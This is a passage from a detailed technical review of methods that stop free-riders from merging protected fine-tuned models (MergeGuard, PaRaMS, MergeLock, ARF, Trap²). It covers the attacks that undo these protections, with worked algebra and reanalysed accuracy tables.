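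The MergeGuard paper also tests the method on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from the anime series *Naruto*, merging the protected model with one fine-tuned on paintings. The merged model no longer drew the anime character, but it still produced pictures rather than the noise that PaRaMS causes. The evidence is a handful of sample images, without scores.

### Unmask and GradErase

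Chen and colleagues tested two attacks by a free-rider who knows about MergeGuard. The first, Unmask, merges the models as usual and then subtracts 0.3 times the protected model's weights. Average accuracy on the protected tasks rose from 40.26% to 64.64%. They conclude that the subtraction removes the defence but also removes essential task information.

With task arithmetic at the same λ, the algebra is starker than that:

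θ_base + λ(θ̂_def − θ_base) + λτ_fr − λθ̂_def = (1 − λ)θ_base + λτ_fr

The protected weights θ̂_def cancel completely, leaving a scaled-down base model plus the free-rider's own update. This is why the result is so close to the base model's 65.12%. Unmask could not have recovered the owner's skill from any model, protected or not, so its failure is not evidence that MergeGuard works.

GradErase retrains the merged model on a small amount of data. The free-rider estimates a direction v in which the defence moved the weights, and removes that direction from each training step g:

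g′ = g − (g · v / ‖v‖²) v

If g is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), for example, the step becomes (0, 1). In a model with hundreds of millions of weights, removing one direction normally changes a step very little, so GradErase is probably close to ordinary brief retraining. GradErase raised average accuracy to 51.77%, with 76.60% on RESISC45 and 10.28% on MNIST. The RESISC45 result is within 10 points of the unprotected merge, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that a gap of at least 20% remains on every task under both attacks.

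Both attacks are weak. A more obvious one would keep the protected update's coefficient at 1 and add the free-rider's update with a small coefficient. This merge starts from the working protected model, so the owner's skill is intact at the outset. Unlike with PaRaMS, the free-rider's update would be added to the right neurons. The weights that stage one shrank might still harm the merge, and Chen and colleagues don't report this test. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* presents a later defence, Trap², which trains the update to fail when a merge rescales it.

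### The angle between two updates

Chen and colleagues explain MergeGuard's effect by geometry. In their account, two models merge well when their updates point in compatible directions, and MergeGuard turns the owner's update away from the free-rider's. They give the resulting increase in the merged model's loss as

ΔL ≈ λ₁λ₂ ‖τ′_def‖ ‖τ_fr‖ (1 − cos φ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two merging coefficients and φ is the angle between the updates. An angle of more than 30°, they write, is enough to push the merged model out of the shared basin.

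This formula leaves out stage two. Both φ and the length ‖τ′_def‖ refer to the update before the owner applies the mask, and neither β nor M appears. Substituting the published update doesn't solve the problem. In the four-number example, resetting the first weight turns the update by 53° but also shortens it from 0.05 to 0.03, so the formula predicts 40% less interference at a given angle to the free-rider's update. The derivation also models stage one incorrectly, as random noise with an average of zero, whereas the penalty pulls every weight systematically towards zero.

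The factor 1 − cos φ is also doubtful, and Chen and colleagues don't derive it. It is 0 when two updates point the same way, 0.13 at 30° and 1 at a right angle. A standard second-order expansion of the loss around the base model gives the interaction between the updates as λ₁λ₂ τ_defᵀ H τ_fr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss curved equally in all directions, this term would be proportional to cos φ, and updates at right angles would not interact.

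Yet ordinary updates are nearly at right angles to each other. In the CLIP models of Ilharco and colleagues, the largest departures from this were between similar tasks, such as the two sets of satellite and aerial images. *DivMerge* (2025) also reports cosines close to zero for language models, on both classification and text generation. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-8B on easier tasks for software agents and another on harder ones. Their updates had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, an angle of 84° or more. The two merges completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks, and a model trained on both sets together completed 16.1%. These differences were not statistically significant, though joint training did better on a score that gave partial credit.

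All these unprotected models easily pass the 30° threshold, so the condition cannot distinguish them from protected ones. Even two checkpoints from a single training run would pass, since McClendon measured a cosine of about 0.8 between such checkpoints, an angle of roughly 37°.

Several studies have found that models merge better when the angle between their updates is wider. In *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024), merges of CLIP models, including ViT-L/14, improved as the cosine between their updates fell. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes a training method that makes updates orthogonal to reduce interference. Wortsman and colleagues found that when two models were fine-tuned on the same task, the gain from averaging them tended to increase with the angle between their updates.

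*No Task Left Behind* (2025) disputes that the angle matters much. It found no correlation between the accuracy gained from merging and the cosine between each update and the merged one. McClendon points out that two updates can have a small overall cosine and still overlap in the few directions where each is strongest, and interference may be concentrated there. MergeGuard might work by increasing that overlap, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure the overlap or the angles.

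## The anchor-guided attack: undoing the protection with the public base model

PaRaMS, MergeLock and the attention half of MergeBarrier all multiply a model's attention weights by a secret matrix. In June 2026 Guo and colleagues showed that one procedure, the anchor-guided attack, undoes all three. It uses the public base model as a fixed reference (the anchor) and calculates the correction that brings each protected matrix closest to the matching base weights. The free-rider needs only the two sets of weights and doesn't have to know which defence the owner chose.

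Wei and colleagues had already used the base model to realign models protected by PaRaMS, but they looked only for the permutations and scaling factors that PaRaMS uses. For attention, Guo and colleagues search all matrices, whereas the test of MergeLock tried only rotations.

### A scrambled copy of a public matrix

Let W be one of the fine-tuned attention matrices, τ its update and P the owner's secret matrix. The owner publishes

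Ŵ = WP = (W_base + τ)P = W_base P + τP

Guo and colleagues measured the size of each term on the right as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, in two CLIP models, GPT-2 and the language model Qwen2-7B. The second term was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the first. Ŵ is therefore almost equal to W_base P, and anyone who has both W_base and W_base P can calculate P.

Updates are not always so small. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, fine-tuned CLIP on four image datasets and found updates of about 3% to 10% of the size of the base weights. In models for satellite data, attention updates averaged 46% of the size of the base weights over 15 combinations of model and task. When one of these models, CROMA, learned to classify crops, its update was larger than the base weights. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call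 the disparity in size a universal flaw of these defences. However, the attack can still work when the update is fairly large, because its success depends on the update's direction as well as its size.

### Least squares for attention

For each attention matrix, the free-rider looks for the correction T that solves

minimise over T: ‖ŴT − W_base‖²

This is ordinary least squares, and the answer has a closed form:

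T = (ŴᵀŴ)⁻¹ Ŵᵀ W_base

The free-rider then uses ŴT in place of Ŵ. The owner multiplies the output matrix W_O from the left instead of the right, so the free-rider has to transpose it first. Any constant offsets that the owner multiplied by the secret matrix need the same correction.

Guo and colleagues fit the query, key, value and output matrices separately. The defences tie these matrices together in pairs, but a free-rider who doesn't know which defence the owner used can't rely on that. Fitting the matrices separately means the corrections for queries and keys no longer cancel exactly, so the recovered model computes a slightly different function from the fine-tuned one. But small CLIP models recovered from MergeLock still averaged 88.80% on their own tasks, compared with 88.81% for the original fine-tuned models.

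### What the fit recovers

Substituting Ŵ = WP into the formula for T gives

ŴT = WP(PᵀWᵀWP)⁻¹PᵀWᵀW_base = W(WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀW_base

The result no longer contains P. The matrix in front of W_base, Π = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, is the projection onto the column space of W, the set of all sums of multiples of W's columns. The query matrix of one head in the small CLIP model has 64 columns of 768 numbers each. Multiplying it by an invertible matrix mixes the columns but leaves their column space the same, so the owner cannot hide that space. The free-rider takes the base model's 64 columns and moves each one to the nearest point in it.

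The result is the same for every invertible P, however far P moves the weights, so the large distances that Wang and colleagues measured for MergeLock give it no advantage against this attack.

Projecting W onto its own column space leaves it unchanged, so ΠW = W. Since W_base = W − τ,

ŴT = Π(W − τ) = W − Πτ

The recovered weights therefore differ from the fine-tuned ones by −Πτ. Subtracting the base model gives the update that the free-rider can merge:

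ŴT − W_base = τ − Πτ = (I − Π)τ

The free-rider loses the part of the update that lies in the column space and keeps the rest. Multiplying W by some matrix could have produced the lost part, so the free-rider cannot tell it apart from the owner's secret.

In the PaRaMS example, fine-tuning changed a query column from (1.98, 1.01) to (2, 1), and the fit gave (1.988, 0.994). The true update was (0.02, −0.01). The recovered update was (0.008, −0.016), and its squared length was 64% of the true update's.

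A real head loses much less. Its 64 columns span 64 of 768 dimensions, so if the update pointed in no particular direction, the fit would remove about 8% of the update's squared length. But the columns of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so Π is the identity and the recovered update is exactly zero. A free-rider who ran the fit on a whole 768 × 768 query matrix, instead of head by head, would recover only the base model's attention weights.

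The theorem that Guo and colleagues prove does not distinguish these cases. It states that the recovery error is at most the size of the update:

‖ŴT − W‖ ≤ ‖τ‖

The bound holds because a projection never makes a vector longer. But a free-rider who ignored the protected file and used the base weights would have an error of exactly ‖τ‖, which also meets the bound. Guo and colleagues add that the error is tiny compared with the weights, which is true, but so is the whole update, and merging needs the update. A useful guarantee would limit ‖Πτ‖ as a fraction of ‖τ‖. The evidence that the attack recovers skills therefore has to come from the experiments.

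### Matching the neurons

Feed-forward layers need a different method because the activation function allows little more than reordering the neurons. Guo and colleagues compare every protected neuron with every base neuron by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. Wei and colleagues tried a similar realignment on PaRaMS, but they used dot products and also compared outgoing weights.

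Suppose the base model has two neurons with hidden weights (1, −1) and the protected model has (−0.9, 1.1). Each neuron has one input, so the cosine between two weights is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The cosines add up to −2 if the neurons stay in place and 2 if they are swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. The free-rider recovers (1.1, −0.9), which is the base weights plus an update of (0.1, 0.1), and reorders the offsets and outgoing weights to match.

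When the matching is right, the recovery is exact. Guo and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees this, using the distance between a layer's base weights and their closest reordering:

δ = min over permutations S ≠ I of ‖S W_base − W_base‖

The matching finds the true order if ‖τ‖ < δ/2, because the fine-tuned weights are then closer to the base weights in the true order, at distance ‖τ‖, than in any other order, where the distance is at least δ − ‖τ‖. This proof uses distances rather than cosines, but the two agree when all neurons have the same length. In the toy pair, the only other order turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so δ is 2.83. The update has length 0.14, far below the limit of 1.41.

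Guo and colleagues assert that real models easily meet this condition but give no measured values of δ. The condition is demanding because ‖τ‖ combines the changes to every neuron in the layer, while δ depends only on the two most similar neurons. A feed-forward layer of the small CLIP model has 3,072 neurons. If they all had the same length and the update were 5% of the size of the base weights, the condition would fail even if all the neurons were perpendicular to each other. With a 1% update, it would fail if any two neurons had a cosine similarity above about 0.7.

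The matching can still succeed when the guarantee doesn't apply. A distance-based matching swaps two particular neurons by mistake only if their updates differ by more than the neurons themselves do, regardless of changes to the other 3,070. The results suggest that mistakes were rare. PaRaMS shuffles the neurons and MergeLock doesn't, yet after the attack their merged accuracies were within 0.02 percentage points of each other on all eight image tasks. On GPT-2 the gap reached about two points on some tasks, so a few neurons may have been misplaced there.

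### The same idea against hidden weights on phones

Researchers had used public base models this way before, against a different kind of protection. Some companies want to run a private model on a customer's device without revealing its weights. In these systems, a secure part of the processor holds the secrets, while the faster but exposed graphics chip multiplies by scrambled weights. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack that puts one such system's shuffled filters back in order by matching each to the nearest filter in the public model.

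Later systems were designed to hide the resemblance better. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ArrowCloak, which adds multiples of one secret vector to all the columns of a matrix before shuffling them. The attack estimates the secret vector, removes its direction from the weights and matches the resulting columns to the public model. It found between 99.92% and 100% of the correct pairs. ArrowCloak's designers had claimed that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning With Errors, with the fine-tuning update as the error. Liu and colleagues found that the reduction behind this claim runs in the wrong direction, as it does for MergeBarrier.

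*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for these failures. Shuffling and rescaling columns leaves their directions unchanged, and a sparse or low-rank mask preserves most of this information. Owners of open-weight models are in a worse position than the designers of these systems, because a secure processor can subtract a mask after each multiplication, while an open-weight model has to work with nothing hidden from the person running it.

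### Merged accuracy after the attack

Guo and colleagues protected one model at a time, merged it with the others and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. The table gives averages over eight image tasks for the two CLIP models, and over AlpacaEval, GSM8K and MBPP for Qwen2-7B. All the merges used task arithmetic.

| Defence | Small CLIP, as published | Small CLIP, attacked | Larger CLIP, as published | Larger CLIP, attacked | Qwen2-7B, as published | Qwen2-7B, attacked |
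|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23% | – | 84.58% | – | 49.10 | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.49% | 66.39% | 6.05% | 82.72% | 3.08 | 48.93 |
| PaRaMS with 10% zeroed | 5.50% | 64.98% | 5.76% | 81.99% | 3.07 | 47.79 |
| MergeLock | 5.10% | 66.39% | 4.27% | 82.72% | 2.26 | 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32% | 60.80% | 7.00% | 80.05% | 15.80 | 47.09 |
| MergeGuard | 33.97% | 50.56% | 43.41% | 63.60% | – | – |

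Guo and colleagues don't compare these figures with the base model's own score, which a free-rider can get without merging anything. On the same eight tasks, *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.3% for the unmodified small CLIP model and 64.7% for the larger one. An ordinary merge with the small model therefore adds about 19 points to the base model's score. The attack restores about 96% of that gain for PaRaMS and MergeLock, 88% for the PaRaMS variant and 66% for MergeBarrier, but only 12% for MergeGuard.

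The larger CLIP model lost slightly more in recovery than the smaller one, mostly on house numbers (87.91% to 83.14% with PaRaMS) and traffic signs (86.78% to 80.36%). If updates pointed in random directions, it should have lost less, because the 64 columns in each of its heads span a smaller share of its 1,024 dimensions. For those two tasks, more of the update probably lies in the column space, where the fit removes it.

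Guo and colleagues got similar results with two newer merging methods, CAT Merging and LOT Merging, which try to reduce conflicts between updates. With LOT Merging, MergeLock cut average accuracy from 79.16% to 4.85%, and the attack restored it to 78.36%. With CAT Merging, accuracy fell from 70.93% to 5.89% and recovered to 69.86%. On seven text classification tasks with GPT-2, MergeLock lowered average accuracy only from 68.79% to 54.80%, partly because most of these tasks have just two possible answers. The attack brought it back to 67.38%.

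The rotary position encoding in Qwen2-7B limits which query-key matrices the owner can choose, but this would not protect MergeLock from the attack, because the fit gives the same result for any invertible matrix.

Guo and colleagues state that they attack every model in a merge, but their results suggest that they sometimes attacked only the protected one. The fit doesn't depend on the secret matrix, so attacking all eight models would have produced the same eight recovered models whichever one had been protected. Every merge would then have had the same average accuracy over all tasks, but for MergeLock this average varies from 67.02% to 67.38%. A free-rider could probably still attack every model without harming the unprotected ones, because unprotected small CLIP models averaged 88.81% on their own tasks both before and after the attack.

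### MergeBarrier's missing layers and stacked defences

The attack cannot match neurons in MergeBarrier's rewritten feed-forward layers, so Guo and colleagues replace those layers with the base model's, as the free-rider in Li and colleagues' own work did. They then recover the attention weights by least squares. Discarding the feed-forward layers explains most of the gap between the attack's results on MergeBarrier (60.80%) and MergeLock (66.39%).

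The 60.80% accuracy is also the best evidence that the fit recovers real skills. With the base model's feed-forward layers in place, nearly all of the owner's contribution has to come through attention. Least squares on whole square matrices would have returned the base model's attention weights. The protected model would then have added almost nothing, and accuracy on its task should have stayed near the base model's 48.3%. So Guo and colleagues must have fitted each head separately, or done something equivalent.

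The recovery was less reliable in a few cases. With CAT Merging, the cars model protected by MergeBarrier reached only 27.19% accuracy after the attack, compared with 60.42% without protection. On GPT-2, the attack lowered accuracy on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, from 56.99% to 52.64%. Guo and colleagues call undoing the rewritten layers "mathematically ill-posed" and didn't attempt it. But a free-rider can calculate the hidden matrix from the published coefficients, and using it to undo those layers might close much of the remaining gap.

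Combining several defences that multiply weights by matrices makes them no harder to undo than one. Applying one invertible matrix and then another is the same as applying their product, which is also invertible, and two reorderings in a row are equivalent to a single reordering. The free-rider therefore fits the combined transformation in one step, without having to separate its parts.

The experiments support this. Small CLIP models protected by both PaRaMS and MergeLock had an average merged accuracy of 4.73%, and the attack restored it to 66.39%, the same as for either defence alone. Adding MergeBarrier to both lowered merged accuracy to 4.16% before the attack and 60.66% after it. The accuracy after the attack is almost the same as for MergeBarrier alone, because the only lasting loss comes from the discarded feed-forward layers.

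### MergeGuard under the attack

MergeGuard has no secret matrix to undo, yet the attack still raised its average merged accuracy by 17 points on the small CLIP model and 20 on the larger one. The likely reason is the penalty that pulls weights towards zero during fine-tuning. If it shrinks all of a head's weights by 10%, the resulting update is −0.1 times the base weights and lies entirely in the column space. The fit then gives T = 1/0.9, which removes the update and the damage it would do to a merge. The matching step only reorders neurons, so any shrinkage in the feed-forward layers remains, which would explain why the recovery is incomplete.

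How much protection remained depended heavily on the task. With the small CLIP model, merged accuracy returned to within one percentage point of the unprotected level for aerial scenes, satellite images and textures. For aerial scenes, it rose from 29.54% to 59.91%, compared with 60.24% without protection. For handwritten digits, it reached only 49.04%, compared with 97.55% without protection. With the larger model, average accuracy after the attack was still about one percentage point below that of the unmodified base model. MergeGuard resists this attack better than the other published defences, but an owner cannot rely on it for a particular task.

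In the retest, MergeGuard also reduced accuracy for ordinary users more than Chen and colleagues had reported. Standalone accuracy on the larger CLIP model fell from 94.31% to 90.19%, a loss more than twice their figure. On the small model, average accuracy fell from 88.81% to 86.31%, and accuracy on SUN397 scenes fell from 74.54% to 63.82%. Guo and colleagues were comparing MergeGuard with their own defence, so they had little reason to tune MergeGuard carefully.

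### Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues reason that if small updates make the attack possible, an owner should make the updates larger. Their defence, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF), adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that pushes the attention weights away from the base model until they have moved by a fraction ρ of the base weights' size, with ρ set to 0.05. The owner then multiplies the attention weights by secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. ARF leaves the feed-forward layers alone because the matching compares directions, and a larger update doesn't necessarily change those.

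The loss is printed as

L = L_task + λ_dist Σ min(0, ρ‖θ_base‖ − ‖θ − θ_base‖)

where θ stands for each attention matrix in turn and λ_dist is the strength of the push. Taken literally, this does the opposite of what Guo and colleagues describe. Suppose the base weights have size 100, so the margin is 5. At a distance of 2, the bracket compares 0 with 3 and the minimum is 0, so nothing pushes the weights outwards. At a distance of 8, it compares 0 with −3 and the minimum is −3, so the loss keeps falling as the weights move further away, without limit. With max in place of min, the term is 3 at a distance of 2 and 0 at a distance of 8, which matches the description. It is probably a misprint, since runaway weights would have shown up in the protected models' accuracy.

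| Model | Standalone, ordinary fine-tuning | Standalone, ARF | Merged, unprotected | Merged, ARF | Merged, ARF after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | 88.81% | 88.11% | 67.23% | 4.63% | 27.42% |
| Larger CLIP | 94.31% | 93.69% | 84.58% | 4.53% | 29.26% |
| GPT-2 | 81.94% | 80.95% | 68.79% | 52.27% | 54.91% |

ARF lowers standalone accuracy by less than a percentage point on average. After the attack, merged accuracy stays well below the base model's on both CLIP models. Under LOT Merging, the attack did slightly better against the small CLIP model, with an average of 34.28%.

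It is less clear why ARF works. The formula for the recovered update holds for updates of any size, and a distance of 5% should hinder the free-rider only slightly. For example, if a single column is (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 0.05) after fine-tuning, the fit recovers an update of about (−0.0025, 0.0499), nearly all of the true one. The fit loses half of the update's squared length only when the update is as long as the base column, as when fine-tuning gives (1, 1). Whole heads are more fragile than single columns, because an update of ordinary size can exceed the base weights in directions where those weights are small. Even so, Turkoglu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning produced attention updates of more than 5% on three of their four CLIP tasks, so models like those could meet ARF's margin without any push.

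Changing the margin ρ had little effect either. When Guo and colleagues raised it from 0.02 to 0.08, merged accuracy after the attack fell from 28.75% to 26.36%. They tested no values between 0.02 and ordinary fine-tuning, where accuracy after the attack is 66.39%, so the results don't show at what margin the protection begins.

A model trained with ARF may merge badly even without a secret matrix. In experiments on laser-scan segmentation and on mixed vision tasks, de Jorge and colleagues found that merging works best when updates are small and similar in size. If so, the attack may recover the update well enough, but the enlarged update then damages the merge. Guo and colleagues instead argue that the recovery itself fails, and they show a loss plot with the recovered model in a high-loss region. They don't report how well an ARF model merges before the secret matrices are applied, or how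 accurate the recovered model is on its own. Either result would help to separate the two explanations.

ARF has also been tested only against the attack it was designed to stop. Zhou and colleagues proposed a new defence alongside their attack, but they state that they did not adapt the attack to that defence and so do not claim general security. The same caution applies to ARF, because a free-rider who knows about it could try several obvious ways around it.

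The first is to correct queries and keys together. If the free-rider multiplies the query weights by T and the key weights by (T⁻¹)ᵀ, the attention scores stay exactly as the owner trained them, so the recovered model cannot end up in a high-loss region. The free-rider can then search for the T that brings both matrices closest to the base model's, as Tran and colleagues did for ordinary models. The same method works for the value and output weights. ARF enlarges the update but cannot stop the secret matrices from cancelling.

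If the enlarged attention update ruins the merge, the free-rider could give it a smaller coefficient than the rest of the model. This may not help much. When de Jorge and colleagues shrank every update in each layer to the size of the smallest, the merge was hardly better than plain averaging, though none of their models had been trained to resist merging.

The simplest option, as with MergeLock, is to leave out the protected attention weights and merge only the feed-forward updates. The merged model would be very unlikely to score as low as 27.42%, because the base model alone scores 48.3%.

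## Trap²: training an update that fails when it is rescaled

Trap² trains the update itself to resist merging, so the owner doesn't have to keep a matrix secret. The update works when a user adds it to the base model at full strength but usually fails at other strengths. Jang, Kim and colleagues released the method in January 2026 in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* and presented it later that year at the machine learning conference ICML. They wanted a defence for adapters and for networks without attention, which PaRaMS and MergeLock protect badly or not at all.

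### Why adapters need a different defence

An adapter file contains only the update, which each user adds to their own copy of the public base model. The owner can therefore change the update but not the base weights. The paired transformations used by PaRaMS and MergeLock would not work here, because they cancel only when they act on the whole weight.

Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to a query weight of 2 and to a key weight of 3, so their product is 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. An owner who publishes full weights can multiply the first by 10 and divide the second by 10, and the product is still 21 × 0.31 = 6.51. An owner who publishes an adapter can scale only the two updates, to 1 and 0.01. When the user adds these to the original weights, the product becomes 3 × 3.01 = 9.03.

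When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock's matrices to adapters for the small CLIP model, average standalone accuracy fell from 88.12% to 6.25%. Their version of PaRaMS kept standalone accuracy at 87.64% but gave no protection, since merged accuracy was 48.3% with or without it. They drew its scaling factors from the range 0.5 to 1.5, which is a mild test. Even with full weights, averaging with factors in that range changes a coordinate's contribution to the attention score by at most 12.5%.

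Convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, which slide small filters across an image, have no queries or keys to transform, so Jang and colleagues conclude that the earlier defences do not carry over to them. That conclusion is too strong for the part of PaRaMS that shuffles neurons, since Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. But a free-rider with the base model could undo the shuffling there too.

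### The training objective

Let L(s) be the average loss on the owner's task when the update τ has strength s, so that the weights are θ_base + sτ. At s = 0 this is the base model, and at s = 1 it is the model the owner wants people to use. Trap² looks for the update that minimises

J(τ) = L(1) − λ × average over s of [w(s) × L(s)]

The first term rewards good predictions when the update is applied at full strength, and the second rewards bad predictions at every other strength. λ sets how strong the protection is and is not a merging coefficient. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. For image adapters, Jang and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.001, whichever worked better on each dataset.

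Training draws s at random from the ranges 0.05 to 0.95 and 1.05 to 2. The factor w(s) = 1/s cancels a factor of s that the chain rule introduces into the gradient. A small change to τ moves the weights at strength s by s times as much, so at s = 1/8 the gradient carries a factor of 1/8, and multiplying the loss by 8 cancels it.

Suppose that in one training step, the computer takes a batch of images and finds a loss of 0.20 with the full update. It then draws s = 0.125, shrinks the update to an eighth, and finds a loss of 3.0 on the same images. The weighted loss is 8 × 3.0 = 24, and with λ = 0.01 the objective is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04. The computer then adjusts the update slightly to reduce the objective, which lowers the first loss, raises the second, or both. The procedure is the same for full fine-tuning, where the update is the current weights minus the base weights.

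A network with two weights in a row shows how an update can work at only one strength. Let the output be w₂ × w₁ × x, with both weights equal to 1 in the base model, and suppose the task needs a product of 1.2. Ordinary fine-tuning might add about 0.095 to each weight. At half strength, meaning half of each change is applied, the product is 1.10, halfway to the target. Another solution adds 11 to the first weight and subtracts 0.9 from the second, which gives 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. These two large changes cancel only at full strength. At half strength the weights are 6.5 and 0.55, and the product is 3.58. At one eighth strength the product is 2.11.

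Jang and colleagues don't examine whether real Trap² updates contain cancelling changes of this kind. They do offer a theorem about the loss at reduced strength:

L(s) − L(1) ≥ μ(1 − s)²/2 − ε(1 − s)

where ε limits the slope of the loss at s = 1 and μ is the least it curves upwards between s and 1. The theorem holds for any update with such a curve, including an ordinary one, so it doesn't explain what Trap² adds. Its condition also has to fail near s = 0 if the protection works well. The owner cannot change the base model, so a loss that climbs above the base model's level has to come back down before s reaches 0.

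### Merging eight adapters

Averaging eight updates gives

θ_base + (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_8)/8

so each update has a strength of 1/8. If the other seven had no effect on inputs from the owner's task, the merged model would treat those inputs exactly as θ_base + τ_def/8 does, and training has made that model fail. Jang and colleagues checked this by shrinking single adapters without merging them. On all eight of their datasets, accuracy collapsed once they halved a Trap² update, while ordinary adapters stayed fairly stable down to small fractions.

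For the real merges, they used the eight image tasks from the MergeLock tests, but replaced the scene task with one on identifying aircraft models. They protected one adapter at a time and merged it with seven ordinary ones. For each merge, they tried shared merging coefficients from 0.1 upwards and kept the best. The table shows the merged model's accuracy over all eight tasks, averaged over the eight choices of protected adapter. CART, the second merging method, measures each update from the average of the models instead of from the base model and keeps only the update's strongest directions.

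| Model | Base model | Standalone, ordinary | Standalone, Trap² | Task arithmetic, ordinary | Task arithmetic, Trap² | CART, ordinary | CART, Trap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, adapters | 42.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% | 49.6% | 41.3% |
| Larger CLIP, adapters | 60.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 33.6% | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| ConvNeXt, adapters | 54.6% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 49.2% | 14.7% | 60.1% | 47.0% |
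| Small CLIP, full weights | 42.5% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 61.0% | 42.1% |

Trap² hardly changed standalone accuracy on average (88.13% for small CLIP adapters with it, 88.12% without). Accuracy on individual tasks changed more, with texture accuracy falling from 68.7% to 66.1% on the small CLIP model and aircraft accuracy rising from 72.6% to 80.1% on the larger one.

Ordinary merges are a weak baseline for judging the protection. With small CLIP adapters, task arithmetic beat the base model by less than six points, and with ConvNeXt it did worse than the base model. The base model is a better comparison, and merging with a Trap² adapter left the free-rider below it on average under every method that Jang and colleagues tried in these tests. The smallest shortfall was 0.4 points, for CART with full weights on the small CLIP model. Accuracy also varied with the protected task. Under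 task arithmetic on the small model, it averaged 13.4% with a protected cars adapter and 39.5% with a protected aircraft adapter.

### Damage to other people's adapters

Each average covers eight tasks, only one of which is protected. If protection had reduced that task to zero and left the others unchanged, the small CLIP average would have fallen from 48.3% to about 42%. It fell to 23.1%, so the other seven tasks must account for most of the loss.

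The coefficient search supports this. It began at 0.1, and the best setting scored only 23.1%, whereas a coefficient of zero would have left the base model, which scores 42.5%. Adding a tenth of the Trap² update and a tenth of each of the others must already do serious harm.

Merges of two adapters, each with a coefficient of 0.8, also failed on the protected task. They often damaged performance on the free-rider's task too, even though Trap² doesn't train on it. This may be because the easiest way to raise the loss at the wrong strength is to break image features that all the tasks share.

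Jang and colleagues explain the damage by the distance between the two updates. If V is the difference between them, averaging raises the loss on the free-rider's task by at least

μ‖V‖²/8 − ε‖V‖/2

where μ now measures the average curvature along the path from the free-rider's update to the merged one, and ε limits the slope at the start. Given positive curvature, updates that are far enough apart must do harm. Over 56 pairs, the distance had a correlation of about 0.75 with the average rise in loss at the midpoint. They don't report how much larger Trap² updates are than ordinary ones, which would help to show whether size alone does the damage.

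This damage is useful to an owner who wants to deter merging, as it was with PaRaMS. It also means someone could upload an adapter that performs well in every standalone test but ruins other people's merges. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that such a defence could disrupt third-party merging and recommend labelling protected adapters as intended for standalone use.

### Language models

The language-model test used Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of school arithmetic problems, GSM8K and ASDiv. Jang and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter and a protected one for each set, with w(s) = 1/√s instead of 1/s. The protected adapters matched the ordinary ones when used alone. Blending a protected adapter for one set with an ordinary adapter for the other made accuracy collapse over a broad range of proportions.

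The outputs show a complete collapse. In one ASDiv problem, Robin has 18 pieces of gum, receives some more and then has 44. Each adapter trained on ASDiv correctly answered 26 by itself, as did an equal blend of two ordinary adapters. When the blend included a protected GSM8K adapter, the model printed an endless row of hash signs, the symbol that comes before the final answer in GSM8K. With a protected ASDiv adapter, it repeated a meaningless mixture of English fragments and Chinese characters.

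This result comes from one pair of closely related tasks on one model. The method also worked with two variants of LoRA: QLoRA, which compresses the base model, and DoRA, which trains the size and direction of each weight vector separately. However, Jang and colleagues tested these variants only on cars and traffic signs.

### The unexplained accuracy on cars

Ordinary adapters for the small CLIP model reached 99.5% on Cars in these experiments, far higher than other papers report. Guo and colleagues got 76.4% by fine-tuning all the weights of the same model, and *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) gives 74.0% for an adapter. For the larger CLIP model, Jang and colleagues report 99.8%. A public version of that model by the Hugging Face user tanganke, *clip-vit-large-patch14_stanford-cars*, scores 92.7%.

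The data splits described in the Trap² paper don't explain the gap. The paper follows *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) in setting aside 20% of the official test images for validation and testing on the rest. According to PyTorch's *Stanford Cars Dataset*, the official split has 8,144 training images and 8,041 test images, which would leave 1,608 for validation and 6,433 for testing. The reported accuracies fit those numbers. For example, the protected adapter's 99.829% is 6,422 correct out of 6,433, and its best validation score of 99.938% is 1,607 out of 1,608. The evaluation therefore seems to have used the standard test images, and training on the standard training images should have given something like 75%.

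The most likely explanation is that the training data included test images. An ordinary adapter also got every validation image right, which would be surprising if it had never seen them. But nobody has confirmed an overlap.

An overlap would affect protected and unprotected adapters alike, so it wouldn't explain why one merges and the other doesn't. But the standalone result on Cars would no longer be evidence that Trap² preserves accuracy, because accuracy on memorised images is a poor measure of accuracy on new ones. Excluding Cars, the small model's average standalone accuracy is 86.46% with Trap² and 86.49% without it, so the main finding still holds.

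### What a free-rider with data can recover

Jang and colleagues also gave the free-rider 100 images from each of the eight tasks. RegMean uses them to choose each layer's merged weights so that the layer's outputs stay close to those of the separate models. Chain of Merges does the same one layer at a time, accounting for the layers it has already merged.

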